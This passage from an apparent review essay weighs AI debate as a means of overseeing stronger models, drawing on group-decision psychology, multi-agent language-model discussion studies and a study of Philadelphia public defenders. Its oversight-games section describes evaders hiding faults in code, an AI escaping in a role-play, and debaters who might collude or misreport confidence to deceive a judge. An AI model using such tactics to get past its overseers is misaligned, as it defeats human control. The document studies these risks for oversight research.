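3. Members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
4. A member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The card puzzle meets all four conditions. A question of taste fails the first, and a question about an unread story fails the second. When groups answer perceptual or general-knowledge questions, a confidence-weighted average of the members' separate judgements predicts the outcome well.

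In AI debate, the judge takes the place of the group members who are wrong, so the third condition requires the judge to recognize the correct answer when a debater presents it. The fourth requires the honest debater to have enough skill and opportunity to make the case. Equal ability between the debaters does not ensure that either condition is met.

Groups can fail to adopt a correct answer even when simple arithmetic proves it. Problem C in the experiment with ten-year-olds was a version of an old puzzle about a horse trader. In the original, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, but many people say $10 because they count the repurchase as a loss of $10. Only eight of the 13 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer to Problem C, compared with 14 of 15 on the other two problems. In seven of the 13, the most confident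 child did not have the right answer, and three of those seven groups got it wrong.

In 1997, Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek found a similar effect of confidence in pairs solving easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right chose that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. One reason, which Aramovich and Larson identified in 2013, is that people who were alone in having the right answer, and unsure of it, sometimes never mentioned it.

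The rules of a debate require both sides to speak, but a false answer stated confidently can still sound better than a true one stated hesitantly, and a model can write confidently about either.

Discussion can fail in a different way when people misunderstand a concept. Iris Levin and Sara Druyan (1993) gave schoolchildren a problem that depended on the difference between speed along a path and speed of rotation, and discussion made their answers worse. Trouche and colleagues think the arguments for the wrong answer may have seemed better to the children, who had probably never met the distinction. If so, the children weighed the arguments sensibly and still moved away from the truth. A judge who lacks a concept could do the same, even with two excellent debaters.

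### Dissent to order

In most of the group experiments, people argued for what they believed, whereas debaters in most debate experiments defend an assigned answer. Research on the devil's advocate, a person a group appoints to argue against its preferred view, suggests that this difference could matter.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters while keeping their arguments identical. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. One member of each group worked for the experimenters and typed objections from a script.

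In one condition, the others believed that this person sincerely disagreed. In three more, they knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. These groups were told either that the advocate really held the opposite view, that the advocate held the view being defended, or nothing about the advocate's opinion. Afterwards, the participants wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could.

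Only sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions. The devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when the group knew that the advocate really held the view being argued. In an earlier experiment about compensation for an injury, people who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their own view.

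Charlan Nemeth explains the difference in an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She says you cannot really argue with someone who is pretending, because they will not change position whatever you reply. But she makes an exception for an investment firm that requires its staff to spend several days writing out why a decision they have already made is wrong. She considers this close to real dissent because the writer has to take the possibility of error seriously.

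Other research is more favourable to using a devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people who had faced a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who had not. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Over repeated decisions, groups of three invested less in it if their members had started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate. On that evidence, assigning a devil's advocate can strengthen real disagreement but may not replace it.

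Nemeth's result applies only partly to AI debate. She measured how many ideas people had, whereas a judge needs to choose the right answer. Her participants also started with a view to defend, which a judge often doesn't have. Most importantly, her dissenter read from a script. This was necessary to isolate the effect of sincerity, but it meant the dissenter didn't have to find the relevant passage or the faulty step, which is an opponent's main contribution to a debate. An assigned advocate can find a real error even if nobody believes the advocate is sincere.

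The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study also argued for assigned sides, and they still helped judges more than a lone consultant did. The more serious danger is that judges discount everything an assigned advocate says, including valid objections. Judges have good reason to ignore how convinced the debaters seem if they know each would have argued the opposite on request, but they should still count a verified quotation as evidence.

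Debaters also compete, whereas members of a discussion group usually want the same result. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion works best when people disagree but share an incentive to be right. But competition does not always make people learn less. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced discussion of Wason's puzzle with auctions in which each person bid for their own profit. People learned as much from the auctions as from ordinary groups. The paper attributes this to pooled information and the feedback people got from their payoffs. Those payoffs depended on the right answer, whereas a debater's reward depends on the judge's verdict.

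### The restaurant bill

Philosophers ask the narrower question of how much someone should change their mind just because an equal disagrees. They call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same relevant evidence and are equally good at assessing it.

David Christensen gave the standard example in 2007. Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. Two of them, who have the same record of getting such sums right, work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that the first should become much less confident in $43 and consider $45 about as likely, because only the disputed calculation suggests that the other person made the mistake.

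The mathematics supports him, given some assumptions. Suppose each friend is right with probability r, their errors are independent, and they never make the same error. Once they disagree, the chance that a particular one of them is right is

r(1 − r) / [2r(1 − r) + (1 − r)²] = r / (1 + r)

If both friends are right 95% of the time, each of their conflicting answers has a 49% chance of being correct, and there is a small chance that both are wrong. But if the second friend had given an absurd answer, such as $450 per person, which is more than the entire bill, the first could reasonably conclude that the second had made a mistake.

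Thomas Kelly objects that this approach gives too little weight to the evidence. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20% likely. One person reasons well and says 20%, while an equally capable colleague reasons badly on this occasion and says 80%. If both must give the two opinions equal weight, both end up at 50%, and the person who reasoned well has to change their estimate as much as the one who reasoned badly. Kelly thinks each should consider the original evidence along with the disagreement, which gives the colleague who made the mistake more reason to change their estimate.

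Neither friend can tell by introspection who made the mistake. A judge has a similar problem, since the two debaters sound equally sure. But a judge who hears their reasons can go through the sum again, as the two friends would. Kelly's emphasis on the evidence suits that situation better than a rule for averaging opinions.

Two copies of one model with assigned sides look like perfect peers, but their disagreement is no evidence about which answer is right, or even about whether the question is hard. One copy is told to argue for A and the other for B, so they would disagree whichever answer was right.

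If the copies choose their own answers, as in Irving and colleagues' original proposal, a disagreement means that at least one copy has made a mistake, perhaps because of randomness in how the model generates text. Agreement is less informative. Independent friends who both get $43 can be nearly certain of it, but two copies that share every error would always agree, so their agreement would not raise a 95% chance of being right.

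Assigned sides can still produce evidence through what each debater manages to find. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A copy told to attack it finds a convincing flaw in 70% of wrong answers and, through bluff or error, in 10% of right ones. If it finds nothing convincing, the chance that the answer is right rises to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 82%

If the critic does find a convincing flaw, the chance that the answer is right falls to about 18% in this hypothetical example. A weaker critic might find flaws in only 30% of wrong answers, and when it finds none, the chance rises from 60% to just 66%. If a persuasive critic can make right answers look flawed as often as wrong ones, 70% of the time, the judge learns nothing from its criticism, however evenly the debaters are matched.

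Ordering a copy to disagree makes it search for flaws it might otherwise not have looked for. Elasky and colleagues' critic approved a wrong answer to the problem about handing out sweets. If it had been ordered to disagree, it might have reread the question, but to win honestly it would still have had to notice its own misreading.

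## Joint decisions by well-matched and badly matched partners

Christensen's restaurant example assumes that the two friends are equally good at sums. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) measured how well each person in a pair could detect a faint visual signal, and examined what happened to the pair's joint decisions when one person was much better.

On each trial, two displays appeared one after the other for 85 milliseconds each. Both showed six striped patches in a ring, and in one display a single patch had slightly more contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and then they learned which display was correct. The researchers measured the sensitivity of each person's answers and of the joint answers by how steeply choices shifted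 towards the correct display as the difference in contrast grew.

In the first experiment, the weaker member of each of the 15 pairs had more than half the sensitivity of the stronger member. The pairs' joint decisions were reliably more sensitive than those of their stronger members alone (p < .001).

In the second experiment, Bahrami and colleagues created larger differences between partners by secretly adding visual noise to one partner's display, to both, or to neither. When both partners had the same amount of noise, the 11 pairs again beat their better member. When only one had noise, the pairs showed no reliable gain over the better member. When the weaker partner had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair did worse in most cases than the stronger partner alone.

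### Why confidence misleads an unequal pair

Bahrami and colleagues compared the results with four models of what partners might tell each other. Each model predicts the pair's sensitivity from its members' sensitivities, s₁ and s₂. The last two columns give the predictions for a well-matched pair and a badly matched one.

| What the partners do | Pair's sensitivity | 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.0 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
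| Share only their choices and toss a coin | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Learn who is better and follow that person | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share how confident they are | (s₁ + s₂) / √2 | 1.34 | 0.92 |
| Share what they saw and how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.35 | 1.04 |

Only the confidence model fitted all the data. Under that model, the pair beats its better member only if the weaker partner has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity. The second experiment came close to this, with the best-fitting line crossing the break-even point at about 43%.

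The formula comes from adding two noisy readings. Suppose each partner's confidence is the strength of what they saw divided by the typical size of their own visual noise. For a contrast difference of c, the two confidences average s₁c and s₂c, and each varies randomly by about 1. If the pair adds them, the average becomes (s₁ + s₂)c, but the random variation grows only to √2 because independent errors partly cancel. Dividing the average by the variation gives the pair's sensitivity per unit of contrast, (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

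Simple addition gives both partners' confidence the same weight, although the weaker partner's confidence is less reliable. Suppose the stronger partner, with a sensitivity of 1.0, favours the first display with a confidence of 1.0, and the weaker partner, with a sensitivity of 0.3, favours the second with a confidence of 1.2. The pair chooses the second display, even though a strong impression in someone with noisy vision is often noise. If the partners multiplied each confidence by that person's sensitivity, the first display would win by 1.0 to 0.36. This correction gives the formula in the last row of the table, under which a second opinion never lowers accuracy.

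*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* gives the same explanation. People communicate what they saw and how reliable it is as a single ratio, so the listener cannot separate the two.

The stronger partner's possible loss is small compared with the possible gain. For a target that the stronger partner would get right 84% of the time alone, the formula gives 91% for the well-matched pair and 82% for the badly matched one. The weaker member of the badly matched pair, who would be right 62% of the time alone, gains 20 percentage points.

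Two further experiments tested what the benefit requires. When partners could see each other's choices but could not talk, they did no better than the better member of the pair. Partners who could talk still gained, even if they never learned the correct answers. This is encouraging for oversight, where nobody has the correct answers, but these partners had no reason to misreport their confidence.

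The design of the second experiment also put unequal pairs at some disadvantage. The noise moved at random between partners from trial to trial, and nobody told them about it, so they could not learn whose judgment to discount. Partners with a stable difference in skill might do better.

### The more confident answer, with and without a conversation

If sharing confidence explains the gain, the conversation may be unnecessary. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) gave the same visual task to 38 people who worked alone and rated their confidence in each answer. He then paired people of similar accuracy, forming 19 pairs who never met, and rescaled the ratings so that habitually confident people would not dominate.

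The more confident answer on each trial was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Choosing that answer beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs, and choosing the most confident answer from three people raised accuracy to 71.9%.

Choosing the more confident answer backfires on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat included pairs of lines and shapes chosen to mislead people about which was larger. On these, the better partner was right 26.6% of the time, and the more confident answer was right 19.9% of the time. Koriat argues that confidence follows how common an answer is, not whether it is correct. For example, if two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong. Even a perfectly matched pair can therefore do worse by trusting confidence.

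Another of Koriat's studies resembles a debate between copies of one model. People judged the same lines and shapes twice, a week apart. On items that most people got right, the more confident of a person's two answers was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the less confident one. When the two answers came from different people, the gap was 6.6 points. Koriat attributes the larger gap to the greater independence of two people's answers, which correlated at only 0.02, compared with 0.63 for one person's two answers.

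*Does interaction matter?* compared Koriat's rule with real discussion. The two were equally accurate when partners were nearly equally reliable, but discussion was more accurate when their reliability differed more. People who talked took some account of how credible their partner's confidence was, which the rule cannot do.

Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues found in 2015 that when partners differ in ability, people tend to weight their opinions too equally, which is known as equality bias. The review *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that this may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for hard decisions. It adds that group members come to express similar levels of confidence, which makes differences in ability even harder to see. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* points out that the same expression of confidence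 can mean different things from different people.

Working in pairs does not always help. *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* reports an experiment in which pairs could exchange only limited signals, without speech or body language. Their members' first answers, given before any exchange on that trial, were wrong 33.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% and 22.6% for people who worked alone on comparable tasks. Something about working in a pair had already made them less accurate, an effect that simple formulas for combining answers do not predict.

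It is also unclear whether partners only combine two finished judgements when they talk, or keep deciding during the conversation and influence each other's thinking. *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* (2026) still treats this as an open question about Bahrami and colleagues' data.

### Whether language models gain more from discussion than from voting

Language models can also discuss a question and decide together. In the usual procedure, several models answer separately, then spend a few rounds reading one another's answers and reasoning and revising their own. The majority answer becomes the final answer. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, but "discussion" is a better description because there is no judge and any model may change its mind.

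The obvious alternative to discussion is to take a vote on the first answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared the two on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. Each group had five copies of one model. The researchers tested three patterns of communication, each for two, three and five rounds. Of these nine versions of discussion, the table shows the one with the highest average accuracy.

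| Model | One copy alone | Vote of five copies | Best discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting won even though it used fewer answers, since each round of discussion generates five more. But with Qwen, voting's whole lead comes from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and this version of discussion scored 76%. On the other six sets, both average about 73%. With Llama, voting still leads by a little over two points when arithmetic is excluded. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best version of discussion were within half a point of each other on both tasks Choi and colleagues tried.

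They explain the result with a model in which discussion leaves average accuracy unchanged. Imagine that each copy's opinion is an urn of ten balls, six of them for the right answer. The copy answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time. It then adds one ball for each answer it hears from the others. If it hears four answers, about 2.4 of them will be right on average, and its expected share of right balls is

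(6 + 2.4) / (10 + 4) = 0.6

A particular discussion may move towards the truth or away from it, but average accuracy stays the same. A process with this property is called a martingale. Voting improves on the individual answers. If five copies are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, with no change in their average accuracy, their unanimous answer is right only 60% of the time.

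The conclusion depends on the urn model's assumption that a right answer and a wrong one each add one ball, however good the reasoning behind them. The model therefore leaves out any advantage the truth has in an argument, which let a single student with a good argument win over a group in the reasoning-puzzle experiments. Average accuracy in Choi and colleagues' experiments stayed roughly flat across rounds, so their models apparently gained little from one another's reasons.

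Choi and colleagues also gave the truth an advantage by preventing copies from abandoning a correct answer, which raised Qwen's average to between 82% and 84%. A developer cannot do this without knowing the answers. Two practical substitutes, which nudged copies towards the previous round's majority, reached about 76%, no better than voting at the start.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a larger comparison of discussion and voting with 23 small models. They gave both methods the same number of answers, so they compared three copies discussing for three rounds with a vote among nine. Across four tasks, a single copy averaged 80.4%, discussion 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Discussion processed 3.4 times as much text as voting because the copies had to reread one another's answers.

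Ferreira and colleagues also found a software fault that may affect other studies. When a discussion exceeded the amount of text that a model could take in, the software cut it off without warning. Discussion appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points before they corrected this, but the two were level afterwards.

### Groups that mix stronger and weaker models

These groups of identical copies correspond to Bahrami and colleagues' well-matched pairs. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, also mixed models of different ability. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone, Llama 3.1-8B scored 55.6% and Mistral-7B scored 34.0%. They also tested the models on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows the accuracy of the majority answer before and after two rounds of discussion.

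| Group of three | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

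Replacing one Llama with Mistral about doubled the accuracy lost through discussion on all three tasks. But groups of three equal Llamas or Mistrals also lost accuracy on most tasks, so a difference in ability cannot be the only cause. The group with one of each model gained accuracy on two tasks, but it reached only 63.4% on MMLU, almost 20 points below what GPT-4o-mini would have scored alone. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini had one weaker partner, discussion changed their accuracy by between −2.2 and +1.0 points. Changes this small may be noise, since each figure comes from five samples of 100 questions.

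Much of the damage came from models that gave up correct answers, most often when no other model in the group agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues told the models to maximise a payoff for correct answers, but this did not reliably reduce such changes and in many cases increased them.

By contrast, Ferreira and colleagues found that corrections outnumbered harmful changes. Discussion overturned 63.7% of wrong majorities in groups of different models, compared with 42.9% in groups of copies of the same model. Yet across 80 teams of three different models, discussion scored 88.4%, while a vote using the same number of answers from the same models scored 89.4%. A team's accuracy depended on how capable its members were, not on how much they differed.

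A stronger partner helps the weaker ones. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) grouped two copies of one model with a single different model. They measured how much more the two copies improved after the first exchange than a group of three identical copies did. The copies gained an extra 9.6 points on average in the six combinations where the different model was more accurate, and an extra 0.5 in the three where it was less accurate.

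The gain was roughly

gain ≈ κ × lead × uptake

Lead is the newcomer's advantage in accuracy, or zero if the newcomer is the weaker model. Uptake is how often a copy that starts out wrong switches to the right answer when the newcomer has it, and κ is a constant fitted to the data. For copies of Qwen-7B, uptake was about 60% with either of two stronger newcomers. The copies gained 7.9 points on hard mathematics problems with a newcomer 9.1 points more accurate, and 16.9 points with one 21.5 points more accurate. The formula, fitted to other combinations, had predicted a gain of 15.1 points in the second case. Nilayam and colleagues caution that part of the fit is built in, because uptake and gain both depend on the same revised answers.

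A model can often adopt its partner's correct answers and still improve little. On questions that require combining several facts, copies of Gemma-3-12B adopted correct answers from a weaker Qwen model 62.5% of the time. They also adopted many of its wrong answers, and the net gain was only 1.2 points.

This result seems to reverse Bahrami and colleagues' because the two studies made different comparisons. Nilayam and colleagues, who found that a large gap helps and a small one does not, compared the group with its weaker members. Bahrami and colleagues compared the pair with its stronger member. The pair with sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.3 also does far better than its weaker member.

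The language models did poorly by the stricter standard. In all five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could make the comparison, the group's majority answer was no more accurate than the stronger member's best result, so a developer with access to the stronger model could usually ask it alone. A selector that always picked a correct answer when any member had one would have scored 4.7 to 23 points higher than the group.

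More capable models have a similar problem. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) formed teams of four from models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and let them talk for four rounds. The table compares the teams' results on 100 problems from each benchmark with those of their best single member and of a vote without discussion.

| Benchmark | Vote | Discussion | Best single model |
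|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of the score they would get by always choosing the member who is right on each problem. Compared with the best single model, however, teams lose at most two points on four of the benchmarks and more than ten on the fifth.

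Discussion beat voting on all five, unlike in the other studies. A plain vote counts the weakest model as much as the strongest, while discussion at least gives the strongest a chance to persuade the rest. The vote also used less computation, which gave discussion an advantage in the comparison.

The models tended not to defer to the expert, even when it was identified to them. In one exercise, teams of smaller models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One member had the answers and reasoning of NASA's experts. In one discussion, this member explained that a heating unit should not move up the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. Another member called these points valid but still proposed moving the unit up part of the way.

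Telling teams who the expert was did not help in this exercise. Their error was 79% higher than the expert's alone when they had to work out who it was, and 82% higher when the prompt told them. Teams that compromised more did worse. This resembles equality bias, although Pappu and colleagues cite older research in which groups of people did match their expert once they knew who it was. They suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but did not test this.

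### No judge and no assigned sides

These partners, like the student groups that solved Wason's puzzle, seek a joint answer and have no judge to convince. Their results therefore cannot show whether a weaker judge would recognise the better answer.

Partners can also change sides, and if one conforms to the other, the correct answer may be left with no defender. Assigning sides prevents this, but it also keeps one debater arguing for the wrong answer, so the judge has to correct mistakes that partners can sometimes correct for each other. Judges can also conform if several of them discuss their verdict after the debate, as they did on Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models.

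The 41% threshold does not apply to debaters either, because it describes two people with private impressions of a display that has already vanished, so neither can check what the other saw. A debater can quote a passage or point to a faulty step, and the judge may be able to check it. Where the judge cannot check, the cause of the threshold could still matter, because a judge who accepts stated confidence without adjusting for skill will trust a weak debater as much as a strong one. If the debaters are copies of one model, the judge does not need to make that adjustment. But a debater rewarded for winning has no reason to report its confidence honestly, and the model of joint decisions that fitted Bahrami and colleagues' pairs assumes that both partners report theirs honestly.

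## A stronger advocate against a weaker one: AI models and trial lawyers

Partners who decide together can let the better-informed one lead, but in a debate or a trial someone else decides, often without knowing which advocate is more skilled. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones in four games, including debate. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compares murder defendants in Philadelphia who were assigned, effectively at random, either a public defender or a judge-appointed private lawyer.

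The two studies are about different gaps. Engels and colleagues varied how much weaker the judge was than the debaters. In the Philadelphia study, the strength of one advocate varied by chance, while the prosecutors and the courts stayed the same.

### Overseers and evaders

In each of Engels and colleagues' games, an evader (which they call Houdini) tries to get away with something and an overseer (the Guard) tries to prevent it. Models played both roles, and the researchers used the win rates from all the pairings to fit two Elo ratings for each model, one as overseer and one as evader.

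They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability. As a measure of that they took scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They expected a game rating to stay flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then to rise in a straight line, and finally to level off once the model plays as well as anyone can. On the rising stretch,

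game rating = starting rating + slope × (general rating − threshold)

If the slope is 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 50 points in the game. Overseers and evaders have separate slopes, so the same progress in AI can favour either side.

The researchers had models write programs to play a counting game. Two players take turns adding one to four to a running total that starts at zero, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, then 6, 11 and 16. As expected, the weakest models' programs did about equally badly, better models' programs won more, and the improvement stopped among models that had found the winning strategy.

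### Who argues and who judges

In the debate game, two debaters defend opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who can't see any source text reads the exchange and picks an answer. Both debaters count as evaders, and the judge is the overseer. The results have one win rate for each combination of overseer and evader, which implies that the same model played both debaters in any given match. The debaters were therefore always equally capable, and only the gap between them and the judge varied.

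Engels and colleagues tested 13 models on 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The researchers expected the debaters' result because the two debaters argue opposite sides, so a more capable pair makes a better case for both the right answer and the wrong one. They found similar trends on reading comprehension and logic questions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference in either role.

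A flat line is less encouraging than Khan and colleagues' finding that judges became more accurate as both debaters improved. If judges had become more accurate here too, the debaters' rating as evaders would have fallen. But with only 20 questions per dataset, a modest effect in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Success at a 400-point gap

The researchers used their fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. At that gap, people comparing the two models' answers would prefer the stronger model's about ten times in eleven.

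| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after reading both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that the evader hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a narrated role-play | 9.4% |

These estimates go beyond the data. The weakest model scored 1103 on Chatbot Arena and the strongest 1377, so no pairing had a gap of more than 274 points. The estimates also assume that the lines stay straight and that the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps.

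Debate comes out far ahead mostly because guessing works so well in it. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas in the other games, Engels and colleagues note, a player who acts at random almost never wins. The share of the distance from guessing to perfection that the debate judge covers is

(51.7 − 50) / (100 − 50) ≈ 3%

If random play wins almost nothing in the other games, their scores barely change on this scale, and debate drops from first place to last.

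A better reason to be interested in debate is that stronger debaters did no better than weaker ones against the same judge. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the evader's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the overseer's hardly rose at all. The evader's rating rose because stronger models more often wrote a hidden fault that worked, though their working faults were no better disguised.

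Even so, the estimate for debate falls towards 50% as the gap between debaters and judge widens. The debaters' ratings barely moved, so the most likely cause is that a judge further behind learns less from the same arguments, until its decisions are no better than guesses. The estimate also assumes that the debaters keep opposing each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case greater ability would no longer help both answers equally.

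### Closing a large gap in several steps

If a weak model can't supervise a strong one directly, it might supervise a medium one, which could then supervise the strong one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

A hypothetical chain of weak, medium and strong models, with general ratings of 1000, 1200 and 1400, shows the trade-off. Each additional point of general rating adds one point to a model's game rating, whether it plays overseer or evader. The rules also give the overseer a 300-point lead over an evader with the same general rating. When the weak model oversees the strong one, it is 400 points behind in general rating and therefore 100 points behind in the game.

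| Route | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak oversees strong | −100 | 36% | 36% |
| One model in between | +100 | 64% | 41% |
| Two models in between | +167 | 72% | 38% |

One intermediate model helps because it replaces a contest the overseer would probably lose with two that the overseer in each would probably win. A second intermediate model makes each step safer, but it also adds another step that could fail, which lowers the overall chance of success.

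The benefit depends on the 300-point head start. Without it, the weak model has a 9% chance against the strong one directly and a 6% chance if it goes through the medium model, because both steps must succeed and each has a 24% chance. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the two slopes are equal and the rules favour neither side in a match between equals. They calculate that extra steps can raise the chance of success from about 5% to about 95% when the rules heavily favour the overseer and the gap in ability is wide.

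Debate would need much more reliable verdicts to be useful in such a chain. Two steps that each succeed 60% of the time succeed together only 36% of the time, while three steps at 95% succeed together 86% of the time. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the steps are independent. But a medium model that had deceived its overseer would go on to judge the strong one, so one failure could cause the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies could make errors either build up or shrink.

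### The experiment nobody has run systematically

The debaters in this study were always equally matched, so it does not show what happens when the dishonest debater is stronger. No systematic experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have pitted a stronger dishonest debater against a weaker honest one before a fixed judge and measured how accuracy falls as the gap grows. The most direct evidence is still Khan and colleagues' 2024 tournament, in which the judge usually chose the wrong answer when a much stronger debater defended it.

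One difficulty is defining "stronger." Carro and colleagues chose not to report how accurately their debater model answers questions itself, because a debater defending a false answer must also argue consistently against its own knowledge and find evidence that seems to support that answer. Two models with the same test score could differ greatly in these abilities.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) comes close to the missing experiment. One model explains the correct answer in a neutral tone, and another defends a false answer in forceful, emotional language without admitting any doubt. Both have the same word limit, and a judge sees the two answers in random order. The debaters are unequal because of their instructions, not their ability.

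*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used stronger and weaker models to persuade two model judges, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. When only one consultant argued, GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the consultant's strength, while Qwen2.5-7B was swayed about equally by strong and weak consultants. Both judges were steadier when they heard a debate, although speaking order and model strength still mattered. This suggests that an opponent reduces the effect of an advocate's strength, but the experiment did not isolate the case of a strong liar facing a weak honest debater.

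A lone consultant is the most extreme mismatch, since the other side has no advocate. The human part of the same study included judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 who started with the right answer. About 13% of them gave it up after a debate and 36% after a consultancy. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, about 60% gave it up.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that the truth advantage may also shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. In the study, arguing for a true claim helped human persuaders more than it helped language models, and the people did worst when they defended a claim they knew to be false. The persuaders had no opponent, and an opponent might restore some of the truth advantage. But if that advantage fell from 100 rating points to 30, a liar would need a lead of only 30 points to win half its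 debates.

### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

Trials can test what happens when one advocate is stronger than the other, which AI research has not yet done. But a lawyer's effect on the outcome is usually hard to measure because lawyers and clients choose each other. A lawyer with a high win rate may just take easier cases.

About 95% of murder defendants in Philadelphia can't afford a lawyer. Since April 1993, the Defender Association of Philadelphia, a nonprofit public defender's office, has been assigned every fifth one of these defendants. Judges appoint private lawyers, paid by the county, for the rest. The assignment doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence, so the two groups should differ only in who defends them.

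Some defendants don't keep the type of lawyer the queue gives them. If the Defender Association has a conflict of interest, for example, the case goes to an appointed lawyer. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would therefore bring back some of the selection. Anderson and Heaton avoided this with an instrumental variable, which here means comparing defendants by their place in the queue and then scaling up the difference:

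effect of a public defender = difference in outcomes / difference in the share with a public defender

Suppose every fifth defendant is assigned a public defender, and the murder conviction rate is eight percentage points lower for this group than for the other defendants. If 80% of the group keep their public defender and none of the others get one, having a public defender lowers the rate by 8 / 0.8 = 10 points.

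In cases from 1994 to 2005, public defenders lowered their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, their probability of a life sentence by 62%, and their expected time in prison by 24%, compared with appointed lawyers. The number of charges on which defendants were found guilty did not differ. One reading is that public defenders succeeded less by clearing their clients altogether than by getting them convicted of less serious crimes.

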